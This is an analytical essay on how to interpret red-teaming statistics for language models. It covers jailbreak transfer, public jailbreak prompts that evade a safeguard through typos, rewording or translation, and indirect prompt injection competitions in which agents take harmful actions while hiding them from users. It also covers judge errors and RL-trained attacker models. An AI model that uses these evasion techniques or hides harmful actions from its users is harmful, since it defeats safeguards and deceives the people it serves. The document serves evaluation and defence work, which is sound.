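Angell and colleagues measured how similar two models were by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recording each model's internal representations. For every prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two lists overlapped. They also measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never weak for highly similar pairs, though it was sometimes strong for dissimilar pairs too. Similarity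 and the strength of the prediction were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues found experimental evidence that similar representations make jailbreaks more likely to transfer between models. They trained three models to imitate the answers that models from other families gave to harmless requests. This made the representations more alike, with similarity rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with the largest gain. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then became more likely to work on the model it had copied, even though the training had included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

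*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) seems to point the other way. Chang and colleagues used small models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often the models failed to refuse each prompt.

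| What the two models share | Correlation between non-refusal rates | Chance that a prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, dataset and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Dataset and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The dataset made surprisingly little difference when models came from different pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues also tested which of 91 attack templates worked best on each model. The best template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same dataset.

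The results of the two papers are compatible. A correlation of 0.779 is still high, so largely the same jailbreaks are strong against models trained on different data. Chang and colleagues point out that all their models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with requests in the strongest templates. When they subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the difference in correlation between model pairs from the same pretraining run and pairs from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The models therefore differ mainly in which combinations of template and request work, and in which template works best. An attack's failure on one model is fairly good evidence that it would fail on a similar one, but a search for the best attack has to start again after a new pretraining run.

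Using 0.779 or 0.811 as the ρ for a commercial system would be a mistake. Chang and colleagues corrected these figures for the randomness of individual answers, so the correlation between two single attempts would be lower. None of their models had more than a billion parameters, and their automatic judge often missed refusals. An audit corrected the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%, although hand labels on four of the models confirmed that models from different runs were less alike. The correlation of 0.984 is for models whose safety training differed only in the order of examples, and a developer that changes the content of its safety training should expect a lower correlation.

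### Shared sources of attack and defence

Developers can read the same forums and papers as red teamers, and they use what they find to train their safeguards. Chang and colleagues used safety data from a public collection called Tülu 3, which includes jailbreaks gathered from the internet. Some of the prompts in their test set also appeared in this training data, and the researchers had to remove these duplicates before testing. An evaluator who skipped this step would count attacks that the model had already seen in training, paired with the correct response.

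Shen and colleagues chose five public jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 largest communities and combined them with 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times per prompt. This produced 107,250 samples for each version of a model, and they argued that the scale would reduce bias. But all the samples came from 55 jailbreak prompts from 11 communities.

The 55 prompts had an average success rate of 69% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, almost the same on the June version, and 10% on the November version. Success without any jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so the model had not become more likely to refuse harmful questions in general. It also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when they came with a blocked jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves.

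The safeguard was easy to evade. The most effective of the 55 prompts succeeded 48% of the time on the November version. The highest success rate rose to 78% when Shen and colleagues added random typos to 5% of the words, and to 86% at 10%. Rewording by another language model and translation into Chinese and back also made the prompts more effective. So the failure of a known prompt was weak evidence that a slightly altered copy would fail, even though the copy belongs to the same strategy family.

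Two developers' safeguards could both block 1,000 public attacks even if one set recognises the ideas behind the attacks and the other recognises only their wording. A clean record is equally likely in both cases, so it can't show which developer is better protected against new attacks. Another 1,000 attacks from the same public collections would not help either if both developers had trained on those as well.

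Two recent papers proposing new defences, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) and *DoubtProbe* (2026), argue that safeguards trained on limited sets of known attacks struggle with new ones. Both papers offer this as background, not as a measured result, and it helps their case for a different approach. Still, the claim fits what Shen and colleagues found, and Gray Swan planned to keep its leaderboard private partly to stop developers from fitting safeguards to known attacks.

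### Whether public techniques are representative

A developer might reply that real attackers use public techniques too. If most of them copy prompts from websites, a test made up mostly of such prompts would be a fair sample of the attacks the safeguards will face.

Some evidence supports this view. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 79% did so only once, which suggests that most were amateurs. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a few popular prompts came to dominate the simulated daily attacks, though the simulation assumed that users favour prompts that have many votes or are rising fast. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreaks in real conversations were not significantly more complex than ordinary chats, even in specialised communities, and that this did not change over time.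 The finding makes it less likely that most attackers are inventing sophisticated methods of their own, though simple attacks are not necessarily copied.

The argument works best for predicting whether the next attempt will succeed. If most future attempts will use public prompts, a random sample of current attempts would estimate their success rate well, but a red team's prompts are seldom such a sample. A team that rewords five well-known templates 2,000 times each will learn a great deal about those five, but it can't estimate the overall success rate without knowing how often attackers use each one. Those frequencies also change when a developer blocks a popular prompt and its users look for another.

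When the question is whether the next attacker will succeed, the argument holds only for people who copy a prompt or two and give up. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from the smaller communities on the November version of GPT-3.5, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. Someone picking prompts at random from the 129 would have had a 2% chance of finding one of those three on the first try, and a 55% chance of finding at least one within 30 tries. The techniques are public in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from persistence, which a developer can learn about only by observing how long attackers keep trying.

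The argument fails for untried strategy families, because how often attackers use known methods doesn't show whether an unknown one would work. People who want a method to keep working also have a reason not to publish it, and the Discord users who kept their prompts private seem to have understood this. If one attacker in 1,000 had such a method (an assumed figure), a perfectly representative sample of 500 attackers would miss it 61% of the time.

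## Learning within a session and repeated work by the same tester

A tester who has never seen a public jailbreak can still make dependent attempts, because each attempt starts from the result of the last. When a prompt fails, the tester changes it and tries again, so the next attempt is partly a copy and partly an improvement. Copying makes the attempts less informative than their number suggests, though improvement can make them more informative.

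### How a session proceeds

A session usually begins with an idea, such as hiding a harmful request in fiction. The tester sends a first version and reads the response. A flat refusal suggests that the safeguards detected the request, while a partial answer or an error message may show which part of the prompt to change. The tester then sends a refined version. After repeated failures, the tester either switches to another idea or keeps refining the same one.

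Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, describe two sessions from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems that guard a secret. In one, a person built on the earlier responses and succeeded on the 12th attempt. In the other, a program sent small variations on a database query and succeeded on the 614th attempt. Mulla and colleagues think a person would probably have given up after a few dozen.

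Attempts by one user on one challenge counted as the same session if the timestamps of consecutive attempts were no more than five minutes apart. This rule is convenient for sorting logs, but a tester who takes a ten-minute break and returns to the same idea starts a second session in the data, and the two sessions are hardly independent. Manual sessions averaged eight attempts, and automated ones averaged 472.5.

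Testers can also learn within what a report counts as one attempt. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 testers each had up to 45 minutes to draw harmful output from a language model. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded. Attempts averaged 6.7 exchanges with the model, for a total of about 550. Most attempts included several rounds of refinement, so the 82 attempts are not comparable with 82 single prompts.

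### Five ideas refined 40 times each

Suppose a tester spends 200 attempts on five ideas, trying 40 versions of each. Some of the ideas can work against the chatbot, and each version of those has an assumed 10% chance of success, independent of the other versions. The remaining ideas never succeed.

Forty versions of a workable idea all fail with probability 0.9^40, or 1.5%, so a tester who tries a workable idea will succeed at least once 98.5% of the time. The session therefore amounts to roughly five tests, one per idea, each of which almost always shows whether the idea works. Suppose the five ideas are random picks from those the tester might have tried, and a share w of those are workable. The chance that all 200 attempts fail is then (1 − 0.985w)^5. Setting this equal to 5% gives w = 46%, so almost half of the tester's possible ideas could still be workable after a session with no successes.

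The formula for 200 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The 46% is the share of ideas that could work if someone pursued them, so neither figure is a correction of the other. If 46% of ideas were workable, the average attempt would succeed 4.6% of the time, about three times the bound for independent attempts.

Most of the wasted effort comes late in the work on each idea. A tester who initially gives an idea a 50% chance of being workable should lower that estimate to 26% after 10 failures, 11% after 20, 4% after 30 and 1.5% after 40. The last ten failures lower the estimate by less than three percentage points, compared with 24 for the first ten.

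Testers read the chatbot's responses to improve on the first version of an idea. The case for trying each idea once and moving on assumes that the first version is as good as the 40th. The table compares this assumption with another, in which the first ten versions of a workable idea always fail because the tester is still learning how the chatbot reacts. Later versions then succeed 10% of the time, as before.

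| How the tester divides 200 failed attempts | Upper bound on workable ideas if all versions are equally good | Upper bound if the first ten versions always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ideas, 40 versions each | 46% | 47% |
| 10 ideas, 20 versions each | 29% | 40% |
| 20 ideas, 10 versions each | 21% | none |
| 200 ideas, 1 version each | 15% | none |

Where the last column has no bound, all 200 attempts would have failed even if every idea had been workable. A tester who switches ideas too quickly may therefore learn nothing, although trying ten ideas is better than trying five under both assumptions.

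It is hard to measure how quickly refinement helps in practice. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attackers that revise a prompt after seeing the response. One attacker, TAP, had 477 successes against Anthropic's Fable 5, and 247 of them came at the first refinement step. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of its 670 successes came at that step. The yield had fallen sharply by the third step. This doesn't prove that refinement soon stops helping, because the easiest requests succeed first and leave the attacker with the hardest ones. In the five-idea example, first successes would also become rarer with each version, even though a workable idea's chance of success stays at 10% throughout.

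In the Crucible session with 613 failures, a tester who stopped after 40 versions would have missed a workable idea. Most people stop far sooner than 40. If a workable idea succeeds on 10% of tries, as assumed above, eight tries will include at least one success only 57% of the time. An idea that a tester dropped after a typical manual session may well have been workable.

### Concentration of effort in a few testers

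Crucible's records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days. The average user made 128 attempts, but the median was 18, and one user made 37,698, or 18% of the total. The formula for clusters of unequal size uses an average weighted by cluster size, which that user alone raises to at least 6,600. If attempts by the same user had a correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample size for the success rate would be at most about 3,200.

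About 2% of attempts on Crucible succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. The 2% rate is low partly because users made so many attempts at hard challenges. The hardest one received 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, from 311 users, only 14 of whom solved it.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) gives solve rates for a ten-day contest held in September 2025 by two cybersecurity companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 504 registered competitors, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges, and the paper counts only these as active. Among active competitors, 213 (98%) solved the first challenge and 74 (34%) solved the last. This definition inflates the solve rates because it leaves out everyone who tried and solved nothing. The rates among all registered competitors, 42% and 15%, are probably too low because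 some of them may never have tried.

The competitors launched challenges 2,116 times and captured 1,772 flags, the hidden strings that prove a solution. That is a success rate of 84%, but it is closer to a rate per session than per attempt, because a competitor could send many prompts after a single launch. Crucible's 2% is the success rate per prompt, so the two figures are little help in judging which set of challenges was harder.

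Skill made a great difference on the last challenge. Of the 124 competitors who solved at least ten challenges overall, 73 solved it. Of the 93 who solved fewer, 46 tried it and one succeeded. If a company recruited 20 testers who each independently had that one-in-46 chance, all 20 would fail 64% of the time. Five testers with the stronger group's success rate would all fail only about 1% of the time. The one-in-46 figure is very rough because it rests on a single success, but a null result from many weak testers can clearly be less informative than one from a few strong testers.

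Professional exercises often involve few people. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a specialist company recruited seven expert red teamers, who spent a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. That gave each expert about 20 hours on average, enough to pursue many ideas in depth. They could see the AI system's responses and tool use and adapt their next attempts. But for estimating how the next expert would do, the sample is still seven people recruited by one company.

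### The 2026 Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, which had organised the 1.8-million-attempt competition in 2025, published the results of another in March 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools, 15 with coding agents and eight with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

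The participants had 271,588 chats, made 67,634 submissions and succeeded 8,648 times. A chat was one attack and the agent's response to it. After reading the response, the participant could submit the attack for judging or revise it and try again. The success rate was 12.8% per submission and 3.2% per chat. The organisers used the per-chat rate, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unsubmitted chats count as failures, so the per-chat rates depend partly on how well participants recognised their own successes.

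The organisers removed an attempt as a duplicate only if its text, model and scenario all matched those of another attempt, so changing one character was enough to make an attack count as new. Since testers spend most of a session making small changes, this rule would leave nearly all their refinements in the data. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy, but say it is unclear how to remove such repeats. When they used language models to label the strategies, they found only 27, and the average attempt combined four of them. In about half of all attempts, testers argued that the harmful action had a legitimate purpose.

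The 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the chats and similar shares of the submissions and successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 chats each, compared with 79 for the other 414 participants. Because effort was so uneven, the 464 participants are equivalent to at most about 64 equally active testers for estimating the average success rate.

The organisers' confidence intervals seem to ignore this concentration. For agents that use tools, the organisers report a success rate of 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Taken together, the intervals for the three kinds of agent are about as narrow as 210,000 independent attempts would produce, so they can include little or no allowance for clustering by tester. If we assume that the correlation between attempts by the same person was 0.01, and that the busiest 50 testers made 88% of the attempts on these agents too, the interval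 for agents that use tools should be nearly four times as wide, from about 4.3% to 5.4%.

Participants could also move freely between models and scenarios. The organisers gave the models random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically, which spread the default choice evenly across the models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. But a participant could develop an attack on a weak model and then use it on a stronger one. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may have made attacks appear to transfer more easily than they do. It also means the results for the 13 models are not independent.

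One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes. The organisers found it by clustering successful attacks, as in 2025, and keeping the clusters that covered at least three scenarios. The template's cluster contained 63 successful attacks, all from one person. The next three clusters, with 11, 18 and 6 attacks, also came from one person each, so four people with one template apiece produced these 98 successes. A fifth cluster of 19 attacks came from nine people, and the organisers suggest that participants may have reached similar templates because they knew the same techniques. The method could not detect templates that someone reused many times within one or two scenarios, so these clusters probably understate the repetition.

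### What the straight line shows

The organisers plotted each model's cumulative successes against the number of attempts on it, and the lines were roughly straight. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, interprets this as a constant rate of success with no sign of a plateau, and says that more effort always produced more successes. The data support a version of this claim, that participants had not run out of successful attacks when the competition ended and that a longer competition would very likely have produced more.

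The straight lines do not show whether testers learned. Suppose experienced testers make the first 1,000 attempts on a model and succeed 3% of the time, for 30 successes. They then improve to 5% but make only half of the next 1,000 attempts, while newcomers with a 1% success rate make the rest. The second 1,000 attempts also produce 30 successes, so the line stays straight even though the experienced testers improved. These numbers are hypothetical, but the competition did allow the mix of participants and targets to change. It added new scenarios in waves and included GPT-5.1 only in the last one. A better test of learning would track each person's success rate from their first attempt on a target to their last.

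A straight line also doesn't show that attempts were independent. Its slope is the average success rate, whereas dependence affects how successes cluster along the line. In the competition, the success counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models rose faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants were reapplying effective strategies they had found. Sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of templates that worked widely.

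The lines also plot all successes, whether or not they revealed a new weakness. Thirteen models and 41 scenarios make at most 533 model-scenario combinations, so at least 93% of the 8,648 successes were against a combination already broken. Repeats have some value because a second success makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. When the organisers later reran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. But the number of combinations broken for the first time has to level off eventually, even if successes keep accumulating at the same rate. A plot of distinct strategies discovered would be more useful to a developer worried about untried strategy families.

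Testers' adaptation makes the raw number of attempts a poor sample size, but it also makes competitions more realistic, which is a good reason to hold them. Real attackers also learn and reuse whatever works. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contributed to the analysis, similarly argues that adversaries constantly tailor their techniques to particular defences, which fixed sets of attacks can't reproduce.

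### Leaderboards, chat groups and stopping rules

Prize rules affect which attempts people make. The 2025 competition rewarded speed and the total number of successes. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants earned no extra points for beating the same model twice on the same behaviour. A participant with a working attack therefore had good reason to stop using it on that target and immediately try it on the next one.

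Other scoring systems give people more reason to look for something new. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Teams earned points for each level they solved, with more for harder levels, so a team could gain more by working on a defence that had stopped the other teams than by solving another easy level. Ties at the top still went to the team with the earlier average solving time, which favoured attacks that teams already knew.

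Conversation between testers can also make their attempts dependent. The 2025 rules banned participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the event, but people can discuss general approaches on Gray Swan's official Discord server without posting a working prompt.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how often people copy attacks they can read in Tensor Trust, an online game. Players write instructions for a language model that guards an account and try to break into other players' accounts. Each player could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. Within a week, players used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the time and had never reached them. Of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker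 had earlier received from someone else.

Players rarely reused failed attacks, even when the model's reply had looked like a success. Successful attacks recur because people copy them. In a competition without a shared record, failed attacks can recur too, because testers don't see each other's failures and several of them can spend hours on the same hopeless idea.

The raw total of 563,349 records in the game's log includes 147,705 that were players' tests of their own defences or trials in a practice area. Chen and colleagues found only 271,378 distinct texts in the whole log when they ignored differences in capitals and spacing.

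When testers stop at their first success, averaging their personal success rates overstates the true rate. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of success. A tester who succeeds on the first try records a rate of 100%, while one who needs 30 tries records 3%. The average of these personal rates across testers is about 26%. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives the correct 10%, provided there are many equally skilled testers.

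The second method can also mislead if testers vary in skill. Suppose half of the testers succeed on 50% of attempts and the other half on 1%, and everyone continues until they succeed. The skilled testers need two attempts on average and the others need 100. A hundred testers of each kind would make about 10,200 attempts for 200 successes, a rate of 2%. The rate is this low because the skilled testers stop early, leaving the less skilled testers to make about 98% of the attempts. A randomly chosen tester has a 25.5% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

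This rule has no effect on a null result, because nobody stops early without a success. However, a developer's freedom to start again can undermine a null result. Suppose a developer changes the safeguards after each bypass, resets the count to zero and finishes once 3,000 attempts in a row have failed. If the changes achieve nothing and each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, each run has a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 failures. Over 20 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reach it. That final run would appear to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 0.1%.

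Real repairs usually have some effect. Among the Tensor Trust players who returned within a week of a break-in, 78% changed their defences. The success rate of attacks from the same family then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. But if the testers who found a bypass retry the same ideas after the repair, their failures mainly confirm that the repair blocks those ideas.

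## Common tools, common instructions and automated attackers

Testers rarely build every part of an automated attack themselves. The attack starts with a list of harmful requests and written instructions. An attacker model turns each request into a prompt, a script revises the prompts that fail, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the responses. Two companies whose testers have nothing in common may use the same list, script and judge, because free public versions exist.

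Three papers used parts of the HarmBench benchmark. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench to compare attacks from its own toolkit of 37 methods. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used HarmBench's version of PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) took 100 requests from HarmBench and also tested its judge.

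Using more attack methods doesn't remove the dependence between attempts if the methods share a component. In OpenRT, every method that needed a language model to write or plan text attacks used DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout. A component common to every attempt puts all the attempts in one cluster, so the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two attempts. If a shared attacker model produced a correlation of 0.02 (an assumed figure), 100,000 attempts would be equivalent to fewer than 50 independent ones for predicting how well the safeguards would work against other attacker models. The shared model isn't a problem if the question is only about attacks by DeepSeek-V3.2.

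Some settings push the correlation close to 1. Feffer and colleagues fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero so that others could reproduce their attacks. Rerunning such a script on an unchanged system should give nearly the same results, so pooling the two sets of attempts would double the count without adding information.

### Errors of a shared judge

Let s be the share of real bypasses that a judge catches and f the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as bypasses. If the true success rate is p, the judge will on average report:

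reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If p is 1%, s is 60% and f is 2%, for example, the reported rate is about 2.6%. A million attempts would give a narrower confidence interval than 10,000, but the interval would still be centred on 2.6%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how large such errors can be. It ran five attacks on four open-weight models and used an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, to flag responses as harmful. People then checked 6,642 of the flagged responses and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its other figures fit this reading.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. This test was harder than most because StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals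 that any judge would recognise.

The errors also varied with the attack, so a shared judge can make one method look better than another. Best-of-N, for instance, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random (an assumed rate), a request that never works would have a 63% chance of being recorded as a success after 10,000 copies. Another attack uses the judge's score to improve its next prompt, which can steer it towards responses that the judge misclassifies.

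For a null result, the bypasses that a judge misses matter more than its false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't measure missed bypasses, because people checked only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight evaluation methods on the same responses. A judge that followed StrongREJECT's scoring guide caught 26% of the successful attacks. JailbreakRadar caught 99%, but only 29% of the responses it flagged were successful attacks.

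If the misses were random, a catch rate of 26% would make the upper bound for a null result nearly four times as high. But a judge might, for example, always overlook harmful answers in a certain format, and a null result would then set no limit on how often those answers occur.

StrongREJECT flagged far too much in one study and far too little in the other. The studies used different versions of it (a specially trained model and a written scoring guide) and applied them to different responses. Developers therefore need to check a judge by hand on a sample of their own results, including responses the judge marked as safe.

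### Panels of judges

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Judges with different names may run on the same model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluators, five of which need a language model to judge, and runs those five on the same model to make the comparison fair.

Using several models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the design-effect formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and no panel with that correlation, however large, could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong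 on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

Some questions are harder than others, which would make even unrelated judges err on the same ones. Kohli tested this explanation by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation dropped to 0.06, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the original correlation.

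*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average correlation, 0.206, for ten open-weight judges, which made them worth 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products sold online, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. These tasks differ from judging jailbreaks, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a developer gains more from adding a judge from a new family than from giving an existing judge a new prompt.

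### Shared instructions

Instructions affect every attempt that testers or attacker models make under them. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some gave criteria for each kind of harm, while others did not define what counted as harmful.

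To test whether this matters, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises for human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with PAIR against five open-weight models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 had usable results.

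| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the harm and the target. Against GLM-5.2, a larger model in the same series, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only that broad category. Naming a narrower category, or one specific harm within it, cut the rate to about 5%. Feffer and colleagues attribute the drop to strong refusal training for severe harms. A tester who used only the detailed instructions would have thought the model much safer.

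The main analysis shows that instructions change how often attacks succeed, but it did not measure whether attacks written under the same instructions resemble one another. At success rates near 17%, the statistical model's estimates of the variation between kinds of harm and between source texts imply a ρ of roughly 0.01 for attempts that share both. If so, 10,000 attempts with one source text and one kind of harm give about as much information as 100 independent attempts about the average success rate across instructions and harms. The estimate rests on only three kinds of harm and five texts, so the true correlation could be quite different.

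Clustering also affects the study's significance tests. Instruction length varies only between the 45 versions, and the use of examples or definitions varies only between the five source texts. The statistical model allows for differences between source texts, harms and targets, but not between the 45 versions, each of which supplied about 460 results. If attempts under the same version had a remaining correlation of 0.01 (again assumed), the design effect would be about 5.6. The gap of 3.1 percentage points between short and medium instructions would then be roughly two standard errors instead of five. Feffer and colleagues warn that the apparent effects of examples and definitions may come from other features of the five texts.

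They also repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, which rewrote the instructions and wrote a new set of attacks. These attacks succeeded more often, but the instructions had the same main effects. Replacing the attacker model but keeping the instructions would therefore probably leave some of the dependence between attempts.

### Attackers rewarded only for success

Some researchers train the attacker model itself. If the training rewards only success, small differences between attack ideas compound. Suppose an attacker starts by using two ideas equally often, one of which succeeds 40% of the time and the other 30%. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies each idea's share of the attacks by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After eight rounds, the better idea accounts for 91% of the attacks, but the overall success rate has risen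 only from 35% to 39%. The attacker now rarely uses the other idea, even though it still works 30% of the time. Real training is less regular than this model.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, observed such narrowing in three training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both small open-weight models. The attacker wrote a group of 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests, and HarmBench's trained classifier scored each attack as a success or a failure. Training favoured attacks that did better than their group's average, so a group in which every attack had the same result provided no training signal. After every two updates to the attacker, the defender learned to refuse a sample of the successful attacks.

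Tava's measure of diversity is called attack diversity retention, or ADR. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests kept out of its training. For each request b, Tava calculated d_b, the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of pairs of attacks. The measure compares the totals over all requests with enough valid attacks:

ADR = Σd_b for the trained attacker / Σd_b for the untrained attacker

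An ADR of 1 means that attacks on the same request are as spread out as they were before training. Tava set the threshold for reduced diversity at 0.75, which is a loss of a quarter of the spread.

| Run | ADR after 24 attacker updates (95% interval) | First-attempt success before training | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0% | 58% |
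| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0% | 77% |

Diversity rose in two of the runs before it fell, peaking at 1.41 and 1.66, and none of the checks after 8 and 16 updates met the criterion for a reduction. The attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, with intervals that extended above 0.75. He stopped training after seeing that the main measure had fallen below the threshold in all three runs, so the intervals in the table are somewhat optimistic.

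The mix of strategy families also changed during training. An automatic labelling method found that none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, but 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three training updates of all runs combined did. At the end of training, this family accounted for 79% of successes in the first run and 32% in the third, where three other families also had substantial shares.

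One possible cause was that the defender learned to refuse more attacks, leaving fewer for the attacker to use. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by training one attacker against a defender that never changed. A second attacker faced a defender that kept learning, as before. A third also faced a learning defender, but the attacker had half the usual learning rate, so each update changed it less.

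| Training arrangement | ADR at iteration 12 | ADR at iteration 24 | Attacks that succeeded at iteration 12 | At iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender (co-training) | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Learning defender, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker lost diversity sooner against the frozen defender, so the loss does not require a defender that learns. By iteration 24, the first two arrangements had almost the same ADR, which suggests that the defender's updates delayed the loss but did not prevent it. The attacker with the lower learning rate kept more diversity but was less successful.

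Tava then matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous iteration. New attacks were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the matched attack had succeeded than if it had failed. This advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed, so an attacker rewarded for success had a steady reason to stay close to what had worked.

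Repetition was clearest in the attacks' opening words. In the co-trained attacker's last four iterations, between 83% and 88% of its training attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six iterations, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. Much as in the example of two ideas, one opening dominated although its success rate was only ten points higher.

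Successful attacks were also more alike than the attacker's output as a whole. This was true at all 72 updates in the three runs of the first study, although Tava cautions that the 72 comparisons are correlated and so are not 72 independent confirmations.

The second study has only one run per arrangement. The first two arrangements had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their ADR differed by 0.16 at the second iteration. The difference was 0.395 at iteration 12, but more runs would be needed to show how much of it the frozen defender caused. Both studies used single messages between two small models, so larger attackers or attacks spread over a conversation might behave differently.

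Both studies also used a single classifier as the judge, and neither checked its verdicts by hand. Some attack patterns may have scored well because the classifier tends to misclassify the responses they produce. In that case, the attacker was partly learning the classifier's errors.

The results also depend on how diversity is measured. Both studies used the same embedding model. A measure based on shared three-word sequences showed no comparable decline, though it was close to its maximum from the start. In one run, the successes became more evenly spread across strategy families while the attacks within each family grew more alike.

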